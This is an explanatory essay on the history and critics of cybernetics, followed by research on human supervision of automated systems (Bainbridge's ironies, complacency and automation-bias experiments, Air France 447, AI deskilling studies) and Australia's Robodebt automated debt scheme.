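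Wiener and Bigelow then described their own gunner in the same way, and in 1943, with Rosenblueth, they extended the description to purposeful behaviour in general. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked Wiener whether he could reduce other mental states to circuits. Wiener asked for a list, and Boring sent him one with 14 entries. Galison thinks that by 1950 Wiener saw no difference between human intention and the self-regulation of a machine.

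In city planning, Galison found the same shift from studying the enemy to studying oneself. After the war, Americans who had surveyed the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki began to ask what an atomic bomb would do to Pittsburgh. Planners then learned to see their own cities as targets and to spread them out.

Galison seems to overstate how far the origin of cybernetic devices determines their cultural meaning when he calls that meaning "indissolubly tied to their genealogy", in a passage that a reader copied to the annotation site Hypothesis. He was more careful in his 2003 interview with Najafi, where he pointed out that the Nazis had developed life jackets in concentration camps, and that nobody who puts one on endorses the camps. He also said that Gregory Bateson used feedback to understand society, not to kill people. But he still warned that anyone who borrows cybernetics also takes on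 some of its military assumptions.

Galison's evidence explains why cybernetics was popular better than it shows what cybernetics did to people. Radar research alone had cost $2 billion, and by 1945 thousands of engineers had spent years building self-correcting devices, so they hardly needed Wiener to teach them to think this way.

### Heidegger on steering

When *Der Spiegel* asked the German philosopher Martin Heidegger in 1966 what was taking philosophy's place, he answered, "Cybernetics." He had explained why the year before in a talk, *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (Heidegger, 2010). He described philosophy breaking up into separate sciences, such as psychology and sociology, and said cybernetics was beginning to reunite them by presenting whatever they studied as a process of information and steering.

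Heidegger thought a deeper change had made this possible. Things had once appeared to people as objects with a character of their own, but now they appeared as stock, which must be available and replaceable on demand. A forest, for example, appears as a quantity of timber that can be ordered. Heidegger held that the same power turns people into stock too, even though they seem to be the ones giving the orders. The term "human resources" gives some idea of what he meant.

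Human freedom is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate everything. Heidegger said that cybernetics for the time being counted the human being as "a disturbing factor". He expected resistance to this way of thinking from people who still saw themselves as free. But in his account, cyberneticians believed they could overcome the difficulty in principle, because freedom itself might come to count as something that can be planned. For instance, an employee might choose freely among four shifts after a scheduling program has worked out that any of them will suit the company. Dubarle had imagined a similar kind of freedom under his governing machine.

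Hyperlogos' *GA14* reproduces a passage in which Heidegger defines cybernetics as the theory of steering the planning and arrangement of human labour. According to the record of his *Seminar in Le Thor 1969*, he said that man does not hold technology in his hand but is "its plaything".

Heidegger did not say that cybernetics caused any of this, only that it could count as a sign of philosophy's end and nothing more. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that people would be freer if Wiener had stayed with pure mathematics. It is also hard to test, because the power he describes belongs to no person or institution, and he doubted that this kind of thinking should have to offer proof. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, Thomson (2025) finds Heidegger's thinking worth applying to genome engineering and synthetic biology, which suggests that little of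 it depended on cybernetics.

The remark about the disturbing factor is more useful than the theory around it, because it describes something that happens in real planning offices.

### Ellul on technique

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, wrote about "technique". In a definition quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*, technique is "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. It includes advertising, accounting and personnel management as well as machines.

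Ellul thought technique grows without anyone directing the whole. In each field, specialists compare methods and adopt the most efficient, and each new method creates work for others. Cars, for example, lead to traffic lights, driving tests and insurance. No single specialist chose the result or can reverse it. According to Kirkus Reviews, Ellul therefore denied that technocrats rule, since each oversees only a small area. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* summarizes his view that it hardly matters whether people learn to use a particular technique well, because its meaning depends on all the others. The Tyee (2018) quotes him as writing that technique "tolerates no judgment from without".

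In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) flatly rejects the idea that computers would take over, as they do in the city of Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*. Elsewhere in the book, he admits that the whole apparatus needs trained, attentive people who will neither strike nor sabotage it, because the damage to everyone would be immense. If strikers could stop the system, then people can still interfere with it, but the resulting damage deters them. They depend on the system, but it lacks the complete autonomy Ellul usually claimed for technique.

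Some cases also count against Ellul. Soviet finance officials blocked OGAS to protect their ministry, regardless of whether the network would have improved efficiency. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Ronald Kline uses the history of cybernetics to argue against technological determinism, by showing the social and intellectual history behind the "information age". The Soviet ministries did buy computers later, as Ellul could point out, but their systems often could not exchange data, a result that a drive towards absolute efficiency should have prevented.

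In "The Absence of Feedback", a section of his book, Ellul argues that when technique causes trouble, the system does not correct the source. Specialists instead add another technique to deal with the effects, as when engineers respond to traffic jams by widening the road, which then fills up. His complaint is that modern society lacks feedback, which is what cyberneticians studied. Wiener had made much the same complaint about organisations in which orders come down and no information goes up.

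### Hayles on Wiener's two selves

The literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999) argues in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled* that Wiener held two conflicting views of the person. As a liberal, he believed in an independent self with a will of its own and a right not to be manipulated, but as a cybernetician he studied flows of information, which continue beyond the body.

Bateson used to ask his students whether a blind man's cane is part of him. Cybernetics treats man and cane as one system because the man gets information about the pavement through the cane. Wiener went further, writing that people are "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves". If a person is a pattern in a flow of information, it is harder to say what a manipulator violates by redirecting some of that flow.

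Hayles thinks Wiener dealt with the problem by drawing boundaries. He contrasted good machines, which are flexible, with bad ones, which are rigid and absorb people. He also warned against extending cybernetics to the social sciences.

She finds a more technical weakness in Wiener and Rosenblueth's 1950 reply to Richard Taylor. Their method was supposed to consider only behaviour, but to show that a clock breaking down at midnight differs from a guided torpedo, they had to discuss what was inside each. She is right, and this suggests that an observer who looks only at behaviour may miss important distinctions.

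Other parts of her argument are weaker. She attributes Wiener's caution about social science largely to erotic anxiety, although he gave ordinary reasons for it. One was that observers change the people they study. A missionary who writes down a language for the first time, for example, may turn his own misunderstandings into its rules. Hayles also says that Wiener offered nothing against mass unemployment except the platitude that men must not let machines take over. That is unfair, because he had offered to help the car workers' union build and own the automatic factory.

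A blurred boundary also doesn't have to weaken a person's rights. If the blind man's cane is part of him, taking it is a worse wrong than stealing a stick.

### Systems that nobody can master

The historian Andrew Pickering offers the best-known defence of cybernetics, or at least of its British branch. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), he argues that Ashby, Stafford Beer and several others were interested in systems too complex for anyone to know fully, such as a brain or a company. People can only act on such a system, see how it responds and adapt.

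His central example is the homeostat, which Ashby built in 1948 from four surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit had a moving needle and sent a current to the other three, so a change in one disturbed them all. A unit kept its settings as long as its needle stayed near the middle of its range. If the needle went too far, a switch with 25 positions changed the settings more or less at random. The four units had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations, and the machine kept changing until all the needles settled. Ashby could reverse a connection and the machine would find a new balance without instructions from him and without any one unit controlling the others.

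Pickering contrasts this with the attitude Heidegger described. The designer of a homeostat sets something going and finds out what it does, rather than forcing the world into a plan. Beer applied the idea when he tried to use pond life to manage a factory. He fed iron filings to water fleas to influence them with magnets, but the scheme came to nothing.

Humility about what one can know does not make anyone gentle, however. Ashby was a psychiatrist when doctors treated severe mental illness with lobotomy and electric shocks, and Pickering shows how well shock treatment fitted the homeostat. If a brain has settled into a bad state, a shock may knock it into another, and the doctor need not understand either state. Pickering also discusses R. D. Laing, the psychiatrist who in 1965 opened a house in London where therapists and patients lived together and tried to adapt to one another. Laing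 and the shock doctors could both say that nobody can master another person's mind, but they drew very different conclusions about what to do next.

### Putting the observer in the loop

Wiener thought social scientists were too closely involved with their subjects to study them well. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, studied this involvement itself. His approach, which he called second-order cybernetics in the 1970s, includes the observer in the system being described. For instance, a head teacher who sets a test learns about her pupils, but she also changes what their teachers teach.

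Von Foerster distinguished trivial machines, which always give the same output for the same input, from non-trivial ones, whose response also depends on an internal state that changes with experience. Non-trivial machines are much harder to predict. With four inputs and four outputs, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible trivial machines, and an observer can identify which one it is by trying each input once. If the machine also has four internal states, there are 16 combinations of state and input, and for each the designer can choose any of 4 outputs and 4 next states. That gives 16¹⁶ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible designs, and although some of them behave alike, an observer who sees only inputs and outputs has little hope of searching through them.

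Von Foerster thought schools try to make children trivial. A pupil who is asked when Napoleon was born and answers "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is correct but likely to be in trouble. Wiener had feared that a ruler might need his subjects to become alike before a machine could govern them, and von Foerster was describing one way to make people alike.

Von Foerster also held that people appeal to objectivity to escape responsibility. For example, an official may say he had to close a clinic because of the figures, even though somebody chose what to count. His own rule was to always act so as to increase the number of choices.

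The rule does not specify whose choices should increase. Letting a landlord evict at a week's notice gives him more choices but leaves his tenants with fewer. An observer who knows that he affects what he observes may also use that knowledge to manipulate people more effectively. For example, a pollster who understands how voters react to forecasts could publish a false one to sway them. Second-order cybernetics makes it harder for such an observer to claim that he was only measuring, but it does not prevent the manipulation.

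Bateson based his own warning on the idea of feedback. In talks and essays of the late 1960s, he argued that conscious purpose selects what people notice. Someone who wants a result looks for the shortest way to it, and so sees only part of a feedback loop that eventually affects him. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT. Farmers spray it to kill insects, and the birds that eat them starve or die of poison. More insects then survive, so the farmers need more DDT. Bateson thought that powerful technology had made such mistakes far more dangerous.

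Nobody sees the whole causal loop, so people who waited to see it before acting would never act. DDT also saved many lives by killing malarial mosquitoes, and biologists working with a conscious purpose discovered what it did to birds. Bateson hoped that art, religion and dreams might correct the narrowness of purpose, but he gave little evidence that they do. His warning is more useful as advice to look for delayed feedback than as a general argument against planning.

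### What a feedback description leaves out

Describing someone as a feedback system does not by itself commit anyone to managing her. For example, a woman with diabetes might wear a glucose monitor. The error is the gap between her blood sugar and a target, and insulin is the correction. If she sets the target and the dose, the loop gives her more control over her own life. Her employer could use the same readings to decide whether she may drive a van. The mathematics would be the same in both cases, because who sets the goal and who sees the data are not part of it.

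The English word "control" can mean either regulation or domination, which makes the two easy to confuse. Johnson shows that early French writers on cybernetics found *contrôle* inadequate because it usually means checking something afterwards. They used several words for the idea, including *régulation*, *commande* (giving an order) and *asservissement* (subordination). One of them, Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, explained *asservissement* by saying that the master commands and the slave gets tired. Polt, in *Heidegger critica a cibernética*, asks whether steering has to involve coercion. In the diabetic woman's case it clearly does not, because her monitor involves regulation but she has no master.

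Wiener described the brain as a kind of computing machine but still objected to lobotomy. In *Cybernetics* he suggested that the operation was popular partly because it made patients easier to look after, and added that killing them "makes their custodial care still easier".

But he had to go outside his theory to make such objections. Suppose that two women arrive at a factory at eight every morning. One likes the job, while the other comes because the manager has taken her passport. A record of their behaviour will show no difference. If the second woman walks out, a scheduling program will register her absence as a disturbance, and the manager will look for a way to correct it. Wiener condemned organisations for using people as cogs and not "in their full right as responsible human beings". The definitions of 1943 do not explain what that right is, or how a person comes to have purposes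 of her own.

Hayles is therefore right that there is a gap between Wiener's theory and his values, though the two do not contradict each other. A manager can use feedback without wronging anyone, but if he thinks only in terms of feedback, he will not be able to tell when he is wronging someone.

### Funders and users

The vocabulary of cybernetics may appeal to people who want an orderly society. *The Cybernetic Apparatus* (Geoghegan, 2012) describes how cybernetics and information theory became an ideal of scientific neutrality and political order in the 1940s and 1950s. Programmes sponsored by the Rockefeller Foundation and MIT, among others, influenced the linguist Roman Jakobson and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who tried to remake their fields as sciences of communication. A sponsor worried about conflict would probably welcome a theory that treats conflict as poor communication,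 because experts can hope to fix poor communication without deciding who is right.

The political meaning of cybernetics changed with its users, which suggests that it had little fixed politics of its own. Soviet writers of the early 1950s condemned it as a reactionary, capitalist pseudoscience. By 1961 the Communist Party had written it into its programme, and it came to serve socialist planning. Najafi and Galison describe it as becoming almost a state philosophy.

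American forces came closest to what Wiener feared in Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost nearly $1 billion a year. Sensors scattered along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos detected movement and signalled a computer centre in Thailand, which directed aircraft to the target. The centre's computers could also release the bombs, so a pilot might do nothing but watch them explode in the jungle.

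The armed forces could probably have built Igloo White even if Wiener had never written *Cybernetics*. Engineers had been working on feedback long before he named cybernetics. Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories, for example, invented his feedback amplifier in 1927.

The military also funded much gentler ideas. Von Foerster ran his Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois largely on grants from the Navy and the Air Force, and developed much of his thinking about observers and responsibility there. Although the sponsors did not dictate his conclusions, their funding affected how long he could continue working. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. Von Foerster could not find enough support elsewhere, and the laboratory closed in the mid-1970s.

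## What happens to people who supervise automatic systems?

Wiener wanted a handle in the first self-steering car so that he could take over. Engineers have built many machines that let a person take over, and psychologists have studied how well people perform in that role. They call the arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had created jobs over the previous 15 years in which people had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

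### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked on human supervision of automatic systems in the 1960s while studying how someone on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steers the arm directly has to keep stopping to see what it has done. It is easier to send the arm a small goal, such as picking up a rock, and let a computer on the spot handle the feedback. Work under the sea raises similar problems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer.

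Suppose that a small unmanned submarine is searching the seabed for wreckage, with a pilot on a ship above. In a later wording of the scale, the levels would work roughly like this:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot plans the search and steers by herself. |
| 2–4 | The computer lists all the possible routes (2), narrows them to a few (3) or recommends one (4). She chooses. |
| 5 | The computer picks a route and follows it if she approves. |
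| 6 | The computer picks a route and follows it unless she objects within a set time. |
| 7–9 | The computer follows its route and reports afterwards, either always (7), when she asks (8) or when its program rates the matter as worth reporting (9). |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores her. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than it may appear to, because if the pilot is distracted for a minute, the submarine stays where it is at level 5 but sets off at level 6.

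Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level, so one number can't describe a whole system. For example, a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray does much of the looking but doesn't treat the patient. The doctor still makes every decision, but she may stop looking carefully at the unmarked parts.

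### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation might make an operator's job harder. She was mainly interested in process plants, such as chemical works, where a computer keeps temperatures and flows steady while an operator waits in the control room.

"Ironies of Automation," Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and wants to eliminate them from the system. He automates what he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate. These are likely to include the hardest ones, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

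Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth, like the bather who kept correcting an old error in her shower. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced. He takes over when something is already wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual. When a reading starts to swing, he may not know whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction.

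The operator's knowledge of the plant also suffers. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator who has to take over in an emergency also lacks a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants manually would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

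Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automated plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

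Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. Managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The computer considers more factors and works faster, so he cannot follow its rules in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task", because if his judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when he and the computer disagree.

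Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, so "impossible" is too strong. A nurse who could not work out the best dose of a drug may still recognise a dose ten times too large, but she is unlikely to notice one that is 20% too large. Bainbridge's point therefore holds for errors that look plausible.

Good automation can also hide a fault. Ashby had noticed that a good regulator blocks information about outside disturbances, and Bainbridge saw that a controller can also block signs of a failing machine, because it keeps compensating until it no longer can. Two years after her paper, an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level for a few minutes, and when the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

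Bainbridge suggested different remedies depending on how quickly a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. If stopping is cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. For slower failures, she proposed that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift or practise on a simulator. Neither prepares them for a specific fault that nobody has foreseen, so training must also teach general problem-solving. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

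### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Bainbridge reported few figures and relied on other people's results. Ten years later, experimenters measured part of what she had described, automation complacency, in which people monitor an automatic system less well after finding it reliable. (The Wiener often cited in this research is Earl Wiener, who studied aviation, not Norbert Wiener.) *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) claimed the first experimental evidence of its effects, from two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail a 24-person experiment that seems to be the first of the two.

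The participants did three tasks at once on a computer that simulated a cockpit. They kept a target centred with a joystick, kept the fuel in its tanks at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

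For half the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, 14 for some participants and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9, so the two halves had equally good software on average.

People with the changeable software were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while those with steady software kept missing far more, perhaps most of them. When the experimenters turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up. Within that group, it made no significant difference whether the software had caught 14 malfunctions or 9, which suggests that people relaxed because its performance never changed, even when it was poor. But with only six people on each kind of steady software, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

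This design supports a causal claim because the experimenters decided who got which software and kept the tasks the same. But the claim is narrower than the word "complacency" implies. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and unnoticed malfunctions corrected themselves after ten seconds, so mostly ignoring the gauges was a fairly sensible use of limited attention.

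The other 1993 experiment supports this reading. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they did it very well, whether or not the software's reliability varied. This doesn't necessarily contradict the half-hour limit on attention, because even the better software left them something to catch every five minutes or so. A modern autopilot fails far less often. Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation that was more than 99% reliable, but did not test it.

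### Following a false prompt

In those experiments, the only evidence that the gauges were wrong came from the gauges themselves, which the participants had stopped watching. Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite other evidence against it, or missing a problem the machine does not flag despite other evidence of it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in 1999 with 80 students on a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), half the students had a computer aid that prompted them to act, and half had only their instruments. The experimenters told all the students that the instruments were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was very good but not infallible.

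| What happened | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The instruments showed a problem and the aid gave no prompt | 41% | 3% |
| The aid gave a false prompt that the instruments contradicted | 65% | No prompts to follow |

The top row compares two groups facing the same events, so it is good evidence that the aid made these students less watchful. The bottom row has no comparison group, but few people would make the same wrong move without a prompt.

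These figures describe only the moments when the aid failed, so they do not show that the students would have been better off without it. Suppose that people respond to every correct prompt and miss 41% of the problems the aid does not flag. If the aid fails to flag a fraction m of all problems, people miss 0.41m of them. This is less than the 3% they would miss unaided whenever

m < 0.03/0.41 ≈ 0.073

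An aid that flags more than about 93% of problems would therefore reduce the number people miss. If people missed everything the aid failed to flag, it would still reduce that number by flagging more than 97%. False prompts would make the aid less useful, as would any tendency to miss the worst problems.

Professional pilots are not immune. In another study, pilots on simulated flights saw a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right rule and did not apply it. Skitka thought people might take the easy route, put in less effort when they share a task, or treat the computer as an authority. (Some may also want to avoid blame, although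 a simulator offers little to be blamed for.)

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found something similar with medical images in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, X-rays of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced doctors graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced doctors were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

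### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the last minutes almost second by second.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge at cruising altitude. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and controls still worked, and the false speeds lasted at most about a minute. The crew needed to keep the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady while following the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

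The pilot at the controls instead pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled in less than a minute. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.) A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and the investigators concluded that the crew had never understood they were stalling.

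Bainbridge would have expected much of this. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and airline pilots hardly ever do it in normal service. They had encountered stalls only in basic training and one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. They had probably never had the chance to acquire the skill they needed, which makes them more like the later generation of operators she described than the experienced operator whose skill has faded.

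But confusing signals also contributed to the accident, and a crew with more practice would have faced them too. The crew got no message that their airspeed readings disagreed. The green bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer vanished and came back several times, and may have encouraged the pilot at the controls to keep the nose up. The stall warning was even more confusing, because below 60 knots the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle and silenced it. A pilot who correctly lowered the nose could therefore set it off again. At least twice, the pilot responded to the returning warning by raising the nose.

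Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in much the same way and kept reasonable control of their aircraft. Some had also skipped the procedure or treated the stall warning as false. Those pilots had presumably had similar training, so lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation. We can see from one accident how poor training, misleading displays and surprise may combine, but not how much each contributed.

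### Does AI make people less skilled?

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation. They describe the person and the machine as two connected feedback loops, a scheme they trace to Wiener, and expect complacency and loss of skill to worsen because learned programs are harder to follow. The prediction is plausible, but they offer a framework and no trial data. Such a system can also become less reliable without any sign. Tan et al. point out that an operator then has to infer the change from a few scattered errors while carrying on with the task.

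The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced such a program in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth in their unaided detection rate.

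This is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors did almost 1,400 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so they may also have been busier or more tired. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is below their earlier unaided rate and suggests that the patients or the workload played a part. A better test would give AI to randomly chosen doctors for some months, then compare them with the other doctors when nobody is using it.

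In an experiment published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and randomly assigned half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. This is good evidence that the assistant reduced what they learned, but it does not show that people lose old skills. Because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it also does not show whether the difference lasts. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who let it write the code, but they had chosen how to use it, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

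In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested that difference more directly with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. Another version of the chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

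There is now fairly strong evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, and weaker evidence that it takes skills away from those who have them. If that pattern holds, the loss of skill would appear slowly, as experienced people retire.

### What works against complacency

Flying has become far safer while cockpits have become more automatic. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a 39-fold improvement. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much automation contributed. Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training improved over the same years. Automatic stall protection very probably prevented some crashes, although the Air France aircraft lost that protection when it lost its airspeed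 readings.

In a Swedish trial, more than 100,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the usual way by two doctors. The group with AI support had 29% more cancers detected, and doctors had 44% fewer readings to do. This is strong evidence that doctors working with AI can do better than doctors alone, but the trial doesn't show how well the same doctors would do if the system failed after ten years.

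Varying the software's reliability kept people alert in the gauge experiment, but no airline would want an autopilot that periodically became less reliable by design. Bainbridge had warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. Handing a task back to the person from time to time is a more practical way to vary the work.

In another experiment described by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1992, 18 people did three cockpit tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. They went through this cycle four times. A comparison group of six never had a task automated and did an unrelated one in the middle ten minutes. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, although the benefit faded with practice, and they were no worse at the automated task when they took it back. Ten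 minutes is far too short to lose a skill, so the result is little evidence about pilots who go months without flying by hand. But a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found that people who took the gauges back from the software for ten minutes detected more failures after it resumed, so a short spell of manual work can reduce complacency.

Training can help as well, if it covers the right skill. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen an automatic aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was still fairly good, even though they said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the moving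 map. An hour of hand-flying each month might therefore not improve the weaker skill.

### Wiener's handle

Wiener thought people might fail to stop a machine mainly because it acted faster than they could understand it. Bainbridge agreed that this was a problem when people check a computer's decisions, but speed explains little of what happened in the experiments or on Flight 447. The participants watching gauges had ten seconds to press a key, and Skitka's students had accurate instruments in front of them. The copilots of Flight 447 had correct airspeeds again within about a minute, more than three minutes before the crash.

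These operators also differed from Wiener's patient with ataxia, who gets no information to act on. They had most of the information they needed but were not looking at it or could not make sense of it. The research therefore supports Wiener's conclusion that people may fail to step in, and adds a cause he gave little attention.

Wiener's artificial hand dealt with lack of practice better than the handle in the self-steering car, because its wearer decides every movement and so gets practice every time he picks up a cup. A passenger in the car may not touch the handle for years.

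## What say does a person keep when software decides about them?

Pilots and radiologists who supervise automatic systems can overrule them. Someone whose benefit claim or loan application goes through a computer usually cannot, and may not know that a computer was involved. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people with little or no human judgement in each case. Wiener's main worry about government by machine was that people would use it to rule other people, so it matters how much of the harm in such cases comes from the software and how much from officials.

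### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Critics called the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it and made 57 recommendations. A law blog's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, while the tax office had figures from their employers, often covering a whole year. The department's program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the program treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt, unless the person could show otherwise.

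Suppose a benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A student earns A$26,000 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She claims the benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them, so she is entitled to the full A$500 each time and owes nothing. The program spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. On that income her benefit would have been A$50, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The total is A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435.

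The same method could miss real overpayments. If a man claims benefits all year and hides one fortnight's pay of A$2,000, his income averages A$77 a fortnight, too low to affect his benefit. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially unlikely to have these, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

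Before Robodebt, officers used mismatches in the data to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, then checked with the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the others had moved house and never saw the letter, and the program treated their silence as agreement. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

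Officials decided that an average would count as proof, and the software calculated the averages and sent the demands. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The method was also unlawful in the manual version that the department ran in 2015, in which staff handled each case and raised debts from the same tax data when people did not reply.

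The government stopped relying on averaging alone to prove debts in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not establish a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. That would bring the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion. The royal commission attributed at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

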